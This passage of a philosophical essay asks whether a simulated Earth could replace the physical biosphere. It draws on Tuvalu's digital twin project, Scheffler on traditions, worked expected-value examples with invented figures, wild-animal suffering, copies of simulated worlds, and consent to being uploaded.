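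Unlike Rabi, a simulation could reproduce every path and rock on Banaba as it was before the mining. Somebody who missed the look of the island might be deeply grateful for that, but a woman who owed a duty to the ground where her ancestors lay would still owe it, and moving into the simulation would take her further from that ground.

People can be attached to their land and still travel widely. In *Our Sea of Islands* (1993), the Tongan writer Epeli Hauʻofa described the Pacific as a sea full of people who had always travelled, traded and married across it, and who still did so with the help of aeroplanes. He objected to outsiders who saw it as a scatter of tiny, isolated places. But the travellers in his essay can send goods home and visit their relatives. Their way of life depends partly on having a home to return to, and a simulation that replaced the Earth would take that home away.

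### Wanting a tradition to outlast you

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler examines why people care whether any of this continues after they die. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. He then borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but no more babies are born. He expects that most of us would be horrified in both cases and would lose interest in much of what we now do. Cancer research would seem pointless if it took fifty years to produce a cure, and even writing a novel might seem less worthwhile. He concludes that in some ways it matters more to us that people we will never meet will live than that we go on living ourselves.

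Traditions make this dependence on later people especially clear. On Scheffler's account, a tradition exists to preserve what people value for longer than any one person or generation lives. A woman who teaches a boy to mend nets as her grandmother did relies on him to teach somebody else. If she learned that he would be the last person to mend a net, she might still enjoy the lessons, but she would lose part of her reason for giving them.

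If the woman values the craft, a running simulation with conscious people in it could give her back that reason. The boy could teach his simulated daughter, which an archived film of his hands could not replace. In an earlier essay on immigration, Scheffler argued that cultures survive only by changing, so it wouldn't be a failure if the daughter invented a better knot. But if the woman values fishing in this particular river, both the craft and the river have to outlast her.

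Scheffler has another explanation of why a future substitute appeals to us less than what we have. As Nebel summarizes his view, valuing something involves attachment, and we can become attached only to things we are acquainted with. Nobody is acquainted with a simulated Earth that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can value it the way they value their own town. This explains why people who want to stay are reluctant to leave, without assuming that the Earth has any extra value. It also implies that their reluctance could fade once they had lived in the simulation for a while. Nebel objects that we seem to have reason to preserve wildernesses that nobody has ever visited, which Scheffler's view can't explain.

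### Tuvalu's digital copy

Tuvalu is already making a digital copy of its homeland because it may lose the original to rising seas. About 11,000 people live on its nine coral islands in the South Pacific. CoastAdapt's *Tuvalu the first nation to develop its digital clone* puts its land area at 26 square kilometres, all of it less than five metres above sea level, so even a modest rise in the sea threatens the whole country.

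*Tuvalu The Disappearing Island Nation Recreating Itself in the Metaverse* (Yeo, 2024) describes a video address that Simon Kofe, then Tuvalu's foreign minister, gave to the United Nations climate conference in Egypt in November 2022. Kofe seemed to be standing on a beach with white sand and palm trees, but the beach was a computer model of the islet Te Afualiku, the first part of the country that Tuvalu had recreated. As the camera drew back, rocks and sand began to move unnaturally, and a seabird flew across a black void.

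The resulting Digital Nation project has three parts, according to *Hope in Tuvalu’s climate change response* (2026), a Devpolicy article by two people who work on it. A "Digital Ark" holds digitized cultural items and practices, a digital twin reproduces the country's land, and another programme puts all government services online. The government has invited citizens to send in their memories, stories and traditions for the ark, according to Firstpost's *Climate change Pacific’s sinking island nation Tuvalu recreating itself on the metaverse*. Surveyors have scanned all 124 islands and islets for the twin with lidar, which measures the shape of the ground with pulses of laser light. Kofe announced in 2023 that the survey was complete.

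The ark and the twin are archives, though people may be able to walk around the twin in a headset. Nobody will live in the twin, and it won't simulate fish spawning on its reefs. The online services are a working institution, but they need physical citizens to use them.

Tuvalu's government wants its digital nation project to keep a record of the culture and to give Tuvaluans better access to public services now. Islands Business' *Hope in Tuvalu’s climate change response* adds that, in the worst case, the online services would let the government function virtually. Kofe's video was also a protest. In a statement reproduced by LS:N Global's *Climate change pushes Tuvalu to become first digitised nation*, he said that "our action alone cannot stop the current trajectory of climate change". Digital Watch's *Tuvalu’s digital nation initiative* also lists drawing international attention as one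 of the project's aims.

The legal purpose, to keep Tuvalu recognized as a state, is the most unusual. Under the standard definition, from the 1933 Montevideo Convention, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. If Tuvalu were submerged, it might lack the first two, and with them its seat at the United Nations and its rights over a very large area of ocean. Its government has therefore been asking other countries to agree that its statehood is permanent, and under its 2020 foreign policy it forms new diplomatic relations only with countries that do. In 2023 it amended its constitution to declare that the state will continue forever, even if it loses its physical territory to climate change. Digital passports and online elections are meant to show that Tuvalu would still have a people and a government for other countries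 to recognize.

The claim that a state can survive losing its land has become stronger since 2022. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that once a state exists, the disappearance of one of its elements would not necessarily end its statehood. That doesn't guarantee survival, and no state has yet lost all its land. But statehood, like money, depends a good deal on what others accept. If enough governments go on treating Tuvalu as a state, it may well remain the same state rather than become a new one, even with its offices in another country and its records on a server. A reef's existence doesn't depend on recognition, so governments couldn't preserve a destroyed reef in this way.

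Meanwhile, Tuvaluans have been gaining somewhere else to live. The Falepili Union, a treaty that Australia and Tuvalu signed in 2023, came into force in 2024. It allows up to 280 Tuvaluans a year, about one person in forty, to become permanent residents of Australia. It also states that Tuvalu's statehood will continue despite rising seas. When the first ballot for places closed in July 2025, applicants and their families came to about 8,750 people, roughly four-fifths of the population. The first of them arrived in Australia later that year. Because the visa allows people to come and go, families might apply for it as insurance, so the ballot figures don't show that four-fifths of Tuvaluans want to give up their islands.

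Pacific writers have objected to parts of this. Taukiei Kitara, a Tuvaluan researcher, and the geographer Carol Farbotko responded to the treaty with an article titled "This is not climate justice". Enele Sopoaga, a former prime minister, attacked a clause that requires Tuvalu to agree with Australia on any security arrangement it makes with another country. He saw it as a surrender of sovereignty, even though the treaty promises to protect Tuvalu's statehood. The Pacific Climate Warriors, a network of young activists, use the slogan "We are not drowning. We are fighting" to reject the picture of islanders as people waiting to be victims.

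The staff members writing in Devpolicy similarly complain that journalists tend to treat their project, the Digital Nation, as a memorial to a place that is already lost. They want the emphasis to shift from loss to hope, so that people can go on living in Tuvalu and others will invest in keeping it habitable. A simulated Earth would also raise the question of whether having a fallback weakens efforts to prevent a disaster. Tuvalu has been building new, higher land on its main atoll, which suggests that its government doesn't think the digital islands are just as good.

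In 2026 Tuvalu was still inhabited and its digital version was unfinished. *Digital Sovereignty and the Future of Nationhood* (United Nations, 2026) reports that Ambassador Tapugao Falefou presented the project in Dallas that April as a way to preserve sovereignty. A month later, Global Voices still described it as an aim in its headline, *Tuvalu aims to become a 'Digital Nation' amid rising sea levels* (2026). In *Tuvalu's digital twin*, in the *Architectural Review*, Verzier (2026) accepts that the twin may preserve statehood but expects it to be "an imperfect copy".

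A perfect copy would still leave some Tuvaluans with a loss. A grandmother in Melbourne might use the ark to teach a child a *fatele*, a traditional song with dancing. If the child learns it well and one day teaches it to others, that part of the culture has moved with them. She might also use the twin to show the child the family's graves, which many Tuvaluans keep close to their houses. The child would see where the graves are and what is written on them, but the grandmother would have to go to Tuvalu to tend them.

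## How to weigh a simulation against extinction

If a catastrophe were about to destroy the biosphere and anyone who didn't enter a simulation would die, many people who want to stay would go in, including some who think a copied valley is worth far less than the original. Their choice would show only that they preferred the simulation to death, not that they considered it an adequate substitute for the biosphere. A real choice may never be this stark.

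A simulation does not become a substitute for the Earth just by being better than extinction. If it did, someone could turn a poor substitute into a good one by making the alternative worse. They could steer an asteroid towards the Earth, for example, and leave the simulation exactly as it was.

Some people could reasonably consider the simulation as bad as extinction, for instance because they think nobody inside would feel anything. *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* discusses zombies, beings that behave exactly as we do but have no experiences. Intuitively, nothing that happens to a zombie can make it better or worse off. The paper considers five explanations of this intuition and finds significant problems with each, and with rejecting the intuition. But people don't need to settle on an explanation to see little point in rescuing a world of zombies.

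Others could rank a simulation and extinction equally because they value a kind of life that a computer can't contain. Brian Tomasik describes Michael Mautner's "biotic ethics", which values the complex properties of cellular, DNA-based life for their own sake. A simulated cell contains only a record of DNA. A follower of Mautner might still see some use in simulated people if those people could one day seed a planet with bacteria.

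A person would rank the simulation below extinction only if they saw something bad in the simulation, such as a risk of terrible lives, or something good in what extinction would leave behind. For example, an ecocentrist might well prefer a virus that killed only human beings to a simulation that engineers built by dismantling the planet, because herons and other wildlife would survive the virus.

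### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the woman from the estuary gives a value of 100 to saving the Earth, people included, and 0 to extinction. She gives 60 to a simulation full of conscious people and 0 to one in which nobody feels anything. The arguments about consciousness have left her undecided, so she puts the chance that the people would be conscious at one half. The expected value of the simulation, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their chances, is

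½ × 60 + ½ × 0 = 30.

She should therefore prefer the simulation to extinction. But suppose there is also a risky plan to save the Earth, which ends in extinction if it fails. If the plan has a chance *p* of working, it is worth 100*p* on her values, so she should choose it over the simulation whenever *p* is above 30 percent, even if it will probably fail.

Now add a one-in-ten risk that the people in the simulation, if they are conscious, will have terrible lives. She values that outcome at −200. A simulation with conscious people is then worth

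0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × (−200) = 34,

and since they may not be conscious, the simulation is worth half of that, or 17. The plan to save the Earth now needs only a 17 percent chance of success. If the risk of terrible lives were more than about 23 percent, the simulation would be worth less than extinction.

More doubt about whether anyone in the simulation is conscious would bring its value closer to zero, but could never change whether it was better or worse than extinction. This is because if nobody inside can feel anything, neither the good lives nor the terrible ones count.

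Her neighbour values only the physical biosphere, and her brother is a hedonist who thinks conscious people in a simulation would be as well off as people on a saved Earth. The table gives the simulation's value to each of the three. A saved Earth is worth 100 to all of them, so by each person's values, the risky plan is better if its percentage chance of success is higher than their figure in the table.

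| | Conscious simulation, if lives are good | Expected value with no risk of terrible lives | Expected value with the one-in-ten risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 60 | 30 | 17 |
| Her brother | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Her neighbour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neighbour should prefer any plan with a chance of saving the Earth, even one in a million. The risk of terrible lives makes no difference to him because he gives no weight to what happens to people. Few ecocentrists are so single-minded. If he gave even 10 to a simulation with conscious people, he would want the plan to have a better than 5 percent chance of success, if we ignore the risk of terrible lives. More surprisingly, the brother should risk extinction for any plan with a better than even chance of saving the Earth. He thinks a good simulation would be no loss, but the simulation might contain nobody who could enjoy it.

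### What the sums leave out

These sums treat everything the woman cares about as amounts of one thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, people who believe there are several basic values struggle to explain how to compare them. She may know that her children matter more to her than the estuary but not know whether the estuary is worth 40 units or 4.

The figure of −200 is even harder to defend. Some philosophers think that no amount of pleasure can make up for certain kinds of agony, such as burning alive. On that view, no number is correct, and even a very small risk of such agony might rule out the simulation. Such a risk would then count against saving the Earth too, since people burn to death here.

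Expected values also don't account for how people feel about risk. A certain 30 has the same expected value as a 30 percent chance of 100, though many people would prefer the certain 30. But the simulation is a gamble too, because a one-half chance of consciousness probably means that either nearly everyone in it would be conscious or nobody would. A cautious person has to compare a 50 percent chance of saving something with, say, a 35 percent chance of saving everything, and could reasonably choose either.

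The total also doesn't show what the woman gives up. Hooker (1996), reviewing an article by the philosopher Thomas Hurka, writes that someone who chooses the greater of two goods can rationally regret losing the lesser one. Many philosophers had thought this possible only if there are several kinds of value, but Hooker agrees with Hurka that it is possible even if there is just one. So the woman might be right to enter the simulation because it has the highest total, and still be right to grieve for the estuary afterwards.

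Finally, these are one person's calculations, and they don't establish whether she may act on them on behalf of her brother and her neighbour, whose calculations differ.

### Predation, hunger and disease

The example leaves out the animals, and an ecosystem with process-level fidelity would have many. A female trout lays hundreds of eggs a year, but in a steady population only about two of her young, on average, live long enough to breed. The rest starve, die of disease or are eaten.

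*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a paper on seeding other planets with life, gives an argument that applies equally well to a simulated river:

1. Most sentient wild animals die young, and often painfully.
2. A faithful copy of a wild ecosystem would contain animals that suffered in the same ways.
3. It is wrong to create suffering on that scale knowingly, unless there is a very strong justification.
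4. So without such a justification, it is wrong to create the copy.

For a simulation, the claim about suffering also depends on the animals being conscious. If they are, there is good reason to expect them to suffer. The paper argues that natural selection favours pain because pain is simple and works well. An animal that feels pain when injured learns to avoid injury, and punishment seems to guide behaviour more effectively than reward. An engineer who copied an evolved animal would copy its pain mechanism too.

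People sometimes reply with what the paper calls the "logger argument". If the suffering of wild animals makes it wrong to copy wild nature, the same suffering ought to make it right to destroy the wild nature we already have, and loggers would be doing the animals a favour. This conclusion is appalling, so the argument that led to it must be flawed.

The paper answers that killing animals is very different from not creating them. Someone who thinks it is wrong to conceive a child and then abandon it need not think that we should kill orphans. Nearly all animals try to avoid death, and people who got used to exterminating them might become more callous in other ways.

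This is a good answer about killing, but it doesn't answer a milder version of the logger argument. Saving the physical river also leads to the birth of millions of trout, most of which will soon die. If such deaths count heavily against simulating a river, they should count somewhat against protecting one. A conservationist could say that the trout alive now have a claim to go on living, whereas nobody has a claim to be created. But that doesn't explain why she wants trout to exist in a hundred years, so she probably also thinks a living river is worth some suffering. She may then find it hard to reject the simulation on these grounds alone.

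Some people deny that the suffering is decisive, because wild animals may have more pleasure than pain. The paper finds the evidence for this weak and argues that a surplus of pleasure is a low standard for creating anyone. It cites Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, where everyone else's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery. Others might say that the value of a living ecosystem outweighs the suffering in it. The paper calls it presumptuous to decide that someone ought to exist for reasons unrelated to how their life would feel. An ecocentrist can reply that a world with trout is better than one without, even if starvation is bad for the trout.

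The paper covers only what is in the animals' interest and leaves open whether benefits to humanity could outweigh it. If the only alternative were extinction, those benefits would be enormous. But a simulation with observer-level fidelity would save people just as well, and it would avoid most of the suffering by leaving out most of the animals. Saving humanity therefore can't justify the pain of a trout that nobody will ever see. Only the value of the trout's own life, or of the ecosystem, could justify it.

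### Taking the suffering out

An operator could include animals in a simulated river without reproducing all the suffering of real ones. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the researcher Anders Sandberg recommends assuming that emulated animals can suffer as much as real ones. He suggests we might give them virtual painkillers or leave out the systems that produce pain.

Leaving out pain altogether would change the ecosystem. A vole without pain wouldn't rest an injured leg, and one that never felt hungry might forget to eat. If functionalists are right, the operator couldn't remove the feeling and keep everything else the same, because the feeling depends on how the vole's brain is organized, and any change that reliably removed it would make that brain less like a vole's.

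A more careful operator could wait until a fox had caught the vole and then switch off the vole's pain. Since the vole was about to die, this would hardly affect its behaviour or the fox's. Switching off pain at the point of death wouldn't help much with starvation or parasites, which can last for weeks and affect an animal's behaviour throughout. The operator could feed the starving voles, but then there would be too many voles, and later too many foxes. Contraception might solve this, but the operator would then be controlling the animals' feeding and breeding, as a zoo does.

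How much this matters depends on why a person wanted the wood. Someone who wants walks with birdsong would lose almost nothing if the voles died painlessly, and might be relieved. Someone who wants to share the world with foxes might accept the contraception too, though with some regret. But for an ecocentrist who values wildness, every improvement in the animals' welfare would also be a loss, because it would put the wood further under the operator's control. No simulation could both reproduce the physical wood perfectly and spare the animals the suffering that occurred there.

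### Living in somebody else's computer

The physical Earth doesn't need anyone to maintain it. In *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that this is a good reason to hope we live on "a large, stable rock". If our world were a simulation, it might be much smaller or more recent than we think, and its existence would depend on whoever was in charge, who Schwitzgebel imagines could be a teenager playing games in his parents' basement. We have little reason to expect whoever runs the simulation to be kind, and they might pause or delete us.

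Some of these worries wouldn't apply to people who moved into a simulation knowingly. They would remember the Earth, and they might have inspected the machine before they went in. But once inside, they couldn't independently check that it still contained everything the operators had promised. Even an honest operator could run out of spare parts. If a computer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing for good each year, it has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, whereas life on the Earth has lasted more than three billion years.

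Fragility alone wouldn't make the simulation worse than extinction. If it stopped without warning after two hundred years, its inhabitants would still have had those years, which they would otherwise have missed. Cruel or neglectful operators could make it worse than extinction by keeping people alive in misery.

Schwitzgebel also thinks that a simulator would make our world's suffering morally worse. A child's death from murder or neglect is worse than the same death in an unforeseeable accident, and a simulator who could cure a disease but doesn't is at least guilty of neglect. Chalmers replies that we already know how much suffering there is, and he isn't sure that learning of an imperfect creator would make things much worse for us. It might even raise our hopes of an afterlife.

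In a simulated Earth, a resident's toothache doesn't seem to hurt any more just because an operator could have prevented it. But she does seem to have a complaint against the operator that she couldn't have against nature, and she may be able to do something about it. If operators answer to the residents, the operators' power over disease is one of the best things about the simulation, though it makes the simulation less like the Earth.

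Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that the vulnerability of emulated minds depends more on institutional design than on individual ethics. The same is true of an emulated world. A kind operator would be poor protection, since a less kind one might take over. The residents would need arrangements that protected them even from bad operators, such as several computers under separate control.

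If everyone entered the simulation, nobody would be left outside to repair the cooling system. Either independent machines would have to do it, and the residents would depend on them, or the residents could operate repair robots from inside. Operating the robots themselves would free the residents from relying on outsiders, but it would make whoever controlled the robots very powerful.

### More than one copy

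Several computers could each run the whole simulated Earth. If the programs started from the same data and received the same inputs, the worlds would stay identical. A second computer protects against failure. If each has a 20 percent chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 4 percent. But an operator might go further and claim that ten identical Earths are ten times as good as one.

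Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, tests this claim with a thought experiment about a group of 21-year-olds who are dying of a disease that has left their brains intact, with just enough time left to scan them. Scientists can give each of *N* different people one simulated life, or give one of them, Alice, exactly the same life *N* times. Nobody outside will observe these lives, and no Alice will know about the others. Alice's life is as good as anyone else's, and copying her is cheaper because she needs only one scan. If every life adds its full value *V*, both options are worth *NV*, and the scientists should choose the cheaper one and copy Alice.

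Kent describes two ways of resisting this conclusion. Replication futility is the view that repeating Alice's life adds nothing to living it once. Replication inferiority is the weaker view that repeating her life is less valuable than creating different ones. Kent finds it hard not to think that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. It may also be unfair for Alice to get *N* lives while everyone else gets none. Similarly, an operator with room for ten simulated countries should presumably not fill it with ten copies of the same country.

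Copies that differ slightly raise the same problem. If an exact copy of Alice's life adds nothing, a copy in which one patch of red looks a little darker for a moment can't add much. Kent asks whether there could be a measure *d*(*L*, *L′*) of how different two lives are, which would let us say how similar they must be before the second adds little. He warns against using such a measure to discount existing people, and suggests treating any two of them as infinitely different.

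He is less sure about other animals, and asks whether one worker ant's life differs much from another's. If it doesn't, replication inferiority might encourage an operator to simulate only a few ants, much as Moravec proposed to compress away whatever was redundant. An ecocentrist would object that an anthill needs its ants, even if they are alike.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so the pain would be no reason against making the copy. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere already. On the one-experience view, torturing someone would then never add any pain to the universe, which is very hard to believe.

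Kent points out that a person can accept this and still hold that a second copy of a happy life has no further value. But it is much harder to say that a second copy of an agonizing life does no further harm. Many people may therefore want to count copies of terrible lives in full and copies of good lives hardly at all.

These views give very different values for ten identical simulated Earths. One was worth 17 to the woman from the estuary once she had allowed for terrible lives. If copies never count, ten are worth 17 as well. If they always count in full, ten are worth 170, which is more than saving the physical Earth for certain. If only the terrible ones count in full, the good outcome is still worth 60 but the terrible one is worth −2,000, and the expected value is

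½ × (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 2,000) = −73.

The operator's nine extra Earths would then make the rescue worse than extinction. Since nobody has settled which view is right, it would be wise to keep the extra copies switched off until someone needs them.

Even the number of copies can be unclear. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise and insulating the halves from each other, which leaves two computers doing what one did before. He thinks adding the insulation creates a second stream of experience, because each half could then respond differently from the other. If the insulation is partial, he thinks there could in some cases be a fractional number of experiences. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, also argue that the number of conscious subjects can be indeterminate. An operator who ran every calculation twice to catch errors might therefore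 be unable to say whether the simulation contained one population or two.

### A simulation until the Earth is habitable again

A simulation could also be a temporary backup until somebody could restore physical life, perhaps after dust had cleared from the air or the atmosphere had recovered. People who want to stay in the biosphere have much more reason to accept this than a permanent simulation.

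Suppose that restoration has an even chance of working, and that the woman values a restored Earth at 80, because it would lack some of what the old one had. If restoration fails, she is left with the permanent simulation, worth 17. Ignoring whatever happens inside before the return, the temporary simulation is worth

½ × 80 + ½ × 17 = 48.5.

Her neighbour, who cares only about the physical biosphere, might value a restored one at 50. The temporary simulation is worth 25 to him, although the permanent one is worth nothing.

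Most of this value doesn't depend on anyone in the computer being conscious. Even if the simulated people felt nothing for five hundred years, living people later built from their data could still feel the sun. The simulation might not even need to run. A store of scans, seeds and frozen cells would be worth 40 to the woman if it had the same chance of leading to a restored Earth, and nobody could have a terrible life while in storage. Running the simulation provides a fallback and gives people something to do in the meantime. It may also preserve skills they will need when they return, such as mending nets, which a boy can't learn while he is in storage.

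The temporary simulation could serve all five of the values that make people want to stay, but some better than others. Experiences of nature would return even if the simulation had failed to provide them, and people would again live among physical foxes that were undoubtedly alive. Their own survival is less certain, because building a body from data copies them a second time. A person could survive both the scan and the return on the psychological view, but on the biological view she died in the scan and the person who returns is someone new.

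The biosphere's own continuity depends on what the rescuers keep. Alders grown from stored seed would descend from the old ones, and their evolution would resume after a long interruption, but the line of descent would be broken if the rescuers had to build alders from a file. An ecocentrist would find a file much better than nothing, but she would probably prefer something that still contained living organisms, such as a bucket of mud from the estuary.

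A culture can regain its tie to a place only if the place still exists. After a gamma-ray burst, the river would still run past the hill where people buried their dead, and their descendants could fish in it once it had fish again. If the operators dismantle the planet to build the computer, those descendants will have no place to return to. So it matters a great deal whether the computer is on the Earth, in orbit around it, or built from its material.

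*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* makes a related point about option value, the value of being able to change one's mind. People can hardly undo the spread of life across another planet, but if they wait, they can still spread it later. Similarly, a rescue that leaves Earth intact keeps more options open than one that uses it up.

The return would create another problem if the simulated people were conscious. If technicians built a body for each of them and copied in their memories, the originals would remain in the simulation while other people set off for the Earth. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) asks whether it would matter morally to switch off a conscious system temporarily, or to copy it and run both copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks what would count as death for a digital being that could branch into several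 copies or be restored from storage with its memories intact. Until there are better answers, the safest course would be to keep the simulation running for those who remain in it, and people on the restored Earth would have to keep supplying the electricity.

Later generations might also abandon the promised return. After five hundred years, nearly everyone inside the simulation would have been born there and would know the physical Earth only from their grandparents' stories. They might decide that restoring it was a waste of computing power. The people who first went in would have accepted the simulation as a way home, but their descendants could make it permanent simply by not leaving.

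## Who may decide, and whether the Earth could be kept instead

Some people would refuse to enter even a temporary simulation. Suppose a gamma-ray burst will soon reach the Earth. The woman from the estuary wants to go in, but her neighbour has heard all the arguments and said no. The engineers could still scan him while he sleeps.

### Rescuing people who refuse

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when nobody has time to warn him. Mill thought a bystander could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky and the man understands the risk, Mill would warn him and then let him cross.

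Some of the fleshers in *Diaspora* refuse only because they don't believe in the burst. They don't want to suffocate, but unlike the man on the bridge, they have been warned of the danger, and doubting a warning from Yatima and Inoshiro is different from never having heard one. Turning a man back from a bridge also leaves him as he was, whereas a destructive scan takes a flesher's body apart and, if the biological view of personal identity is right, kills him. Rescuers who only wanted to keep the fleshers breathing would have a better excuse for carrying them to a shelter than for scanning them.

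Medical law deals with refusals more like the neighbour's. In 1979 a doctor in Ontario treated Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car crash. Her purse contained a signed card saying she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no blood under any circumstances. The doctor gave her transfusions anyway, believing she might otherwise die. She recovered, sued him for battery and won 20,000 dollars, although the court found that he had treated her competently. An appeal court upheld the award in 1990.

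The doctor wronged Malette by treating her against her wishes, but nobody doubted that the woman who left the hospital was Malette. If the engineers upload the neighbour against his wishes, they wrong him in the same way, and they may not even save him, because the upload may not be him.

They could argue that he has very little to lose. If the biological view is right, the scan takes away only the time he had until Thursday, and if the psychological view is right, it may give him decades. This is a good argument, and they should put it to him. But he might answer that life in the simulation could be terrible and that he would rather die than risk it. Other people may judge that risk differently, but he is the one who would bear it.

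In *could you please stop saying that I advocate killing people?*, an online exchange, a commenter objects to another participant's remarks about virtualizing everyone. The commenter writes that ending someone's experiences without their consent "qualifies as violence", and suggests that the other participant say so clearly if they believe the physical original would experience what the copy does. Someone who believes this isn't proposing to kill anybody, but they would still need other people's agreement, however sincere the belief.

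A scan that left the neighbour unharmed would avoid the charge of killing him. The simulation would then contain a copy who remembered refusing, and who might be delighted or furious to be there. The original neighbour could still object to having been copied. Many countries let people refuse to donate their organs after death, when surgeons can no longer hurt them, and it seems at least as reasonable to let people refuse a living copy who knows all their secrets.

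His refusal doesn't entitle him to stop the woman from going in. The conflict is harder if the engineers need the planet for materials, because then her move requires destroying his home. Governments take land for reservoirs without every owner's consent, but the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) forbids relocating Indigenous peoples without their free, prior and informed consent, and calls for an option of return where possible. A majority vote might justify a reservoir, since the people it displaces can live somewhere else. A vote to dismantle every place where the minority could live would be much harder to justify.

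### Children, animals and descendants

Suppose the neighbour has a four-year-old daughter and refuses on her behalf too. Courts often order blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses when the parents object. The United States Supreme Court stated the general idea in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a case about a girl distributing religious magazines: parents may make martyrs of themselves, but not of their children.

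A judge can order a transfusion with confidence because doctors agree that the child will still be the same person afterwards. The neighbour thinks that the scanner would kill his daughter, and a little over half of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey leaned toward the view that uploading is death, so a judge ought to be more hesitant to order it. But the argument that there is little to lose is stronger for the girl than for her father, because she has no settled view to override. If life in the simulation would probably be good, it seems reasonable to upload her, though she would wake up without her father. A fourteen-year-old who understood the choice and refused would be much more like an adult who refused.

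Animals can't consent, so people have to consider what is good for them. A vet may operate on a frightened dog because the dog will be better off. Whether a scanned heron would be better off depends on the same disputes about survival and consciousness, which herons can't judge for themselves. In 1987 biologists caught the last wild California condor, which brought all 27 surviving birds into captivity. Some conservationists would have preferred to let the species die out in the wild. The biologists could reply that they meant to return condors to the wild, and they began to do so in 1992. Engineers who scanned the herons could make the same defence only if they had a plan to return living herons to the estuary.

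Nobody can ask people born after the move whether they agree to it. Parents choose where their children are born without asking them, and emigrants choose a new country for theirs. But the children of emigrants can often visit the old country and sometimes move back. If the Earth were left intact, later generations in the simulation would have similar options.

### Contentment afterwards

Suppose the engineers ignore the neighbour's refusal. Ten years later he is fishing in the simulated river, and he tells them he is happy and wouldn't go back. They may take this as proof that they were right.

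In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. The title refers to the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the neighbour has stopped wanting the physical river only because he can't have it, his contentment is weak evidence that the simulation is good for him.

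Elster didn't think every change of this kind was suspect. People can learn from experience, and they can deliberately train themselves to want less. He suggested that a preference based on experience is less likely to reverse when circumstances change. For example, a person who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country even when in the city has probably learned something, while one who always prefers whichever they are living in has probably just adapted each time.

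The neighbour may have learned something too. Perhaps he had feared that simulated rain would feel like nothing and, if he is conscious, has found otherwise. Or perhaps he stopped thinking about the old river because it hurt. Elster argued that necessity can't have shaped someone's wish to do a thing if they are free both to do it and not to do it. The engineers could therefore learn a great deal by offering the neighbour a way home, but only if they have kept his home. They would also have to show that nobody had edited his preferences.

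Even if his contentment passed this test, it wouldn't justify what they did. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas left Dax Cowart blind and badly burned. Doctors treated him for months, despite his repeated requests that they let him die. He later became a lawyer, married and said that he enjoyed his life, but he still insisted that the doctors should have respected his refusal.

The engineers also face a problem that Cowart's doctors didn't, because if the biological view is right, the man who refused is dead and the man fishing in the simulation is someone else. The man in the simulation can say he is glad to exist, but he can't forgive the engineers on behalf of the man they killed.

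His contentment does matter for what they do next. If he wants to stay inside, it would be wrong to force him out or switch him off to make amends.

### Whether a fallback makes disaster more likely

In *Why shouldn’t we cut the human-biosphere umbilical cord?*, Holt (2021) sets out the moral case for a civilization advanced enough to live apart from the biosphere, but argues that separation would be inherently risky and would probably endanger the biosphere's ability to function independently.

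One reason to share this worry is that people who depend on the biosphere have a selfish motive to care for it. Farmers who poison their bees may lose their crops, but simulated farmers don't need physical bees. A civilization living in computers needs electricity, metals and somewhere to put its waste heat, and keeping the planet alive may make all of these harder to get.

A simulation could also do harm before anyone entered it, by weakening people's motive to save the Earth. Economists use the term "moral hazard" for people's tendency to take less care when somebody else will cover part of a loss. On the invented values used earlier, saving the Earth was worth 100 more to the woman than extinction, but only 83 more than the simulation. Once the simulation is available, each percentage point added to the chance of saving the Earth is worth 17 percent less to her. It is worth 35 percent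 less to her hedonist brother, and as much as before to her neighbour, who gives the simulation no value. A government that put people like the brother in charge of preventing the catastrophe might do less to prevent it.

But insurance need not reduce care by much in practice. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that compulsory safety equipment in American cars had led people to drive more dangerously, which offset its benefits. Later research on seat-belt laws found that they saved lives, with little sign that belted drivers took more risks. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, is a closer comparison because many people fear that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) tested this on more than 650 people in Germany. Those who learned about geoengineering did more to offset emissions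 than those who didn't. Perhaps learning that scientists were considering something so drastic made climate change seem more serious.

A simulated Earth might have the same effect on people who regard it as a desperate measure. Tuvalu has kept building new land while making a digital copy of its existing land. But in these cases hardly anyone thinks the fallback is as good as the original. Insurers reduce moral hazard by leaving customers with part of the loss and by requiring precautions such as smoke alarms. The simulation's planners could require governments to pay for prevention first and avoid advertising the simulation as a complete replacement for the Earth.

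Holt concludes that becoming materially independent of the biosphere can't justify damaging what remains of it, but allows separation if its purpose is to reduce the harm we do to it. Volunteers who moved into computers so that rivers could recover might meet that condition. People who want to stay might then be told that they ought to leave for the biosphere's sake.

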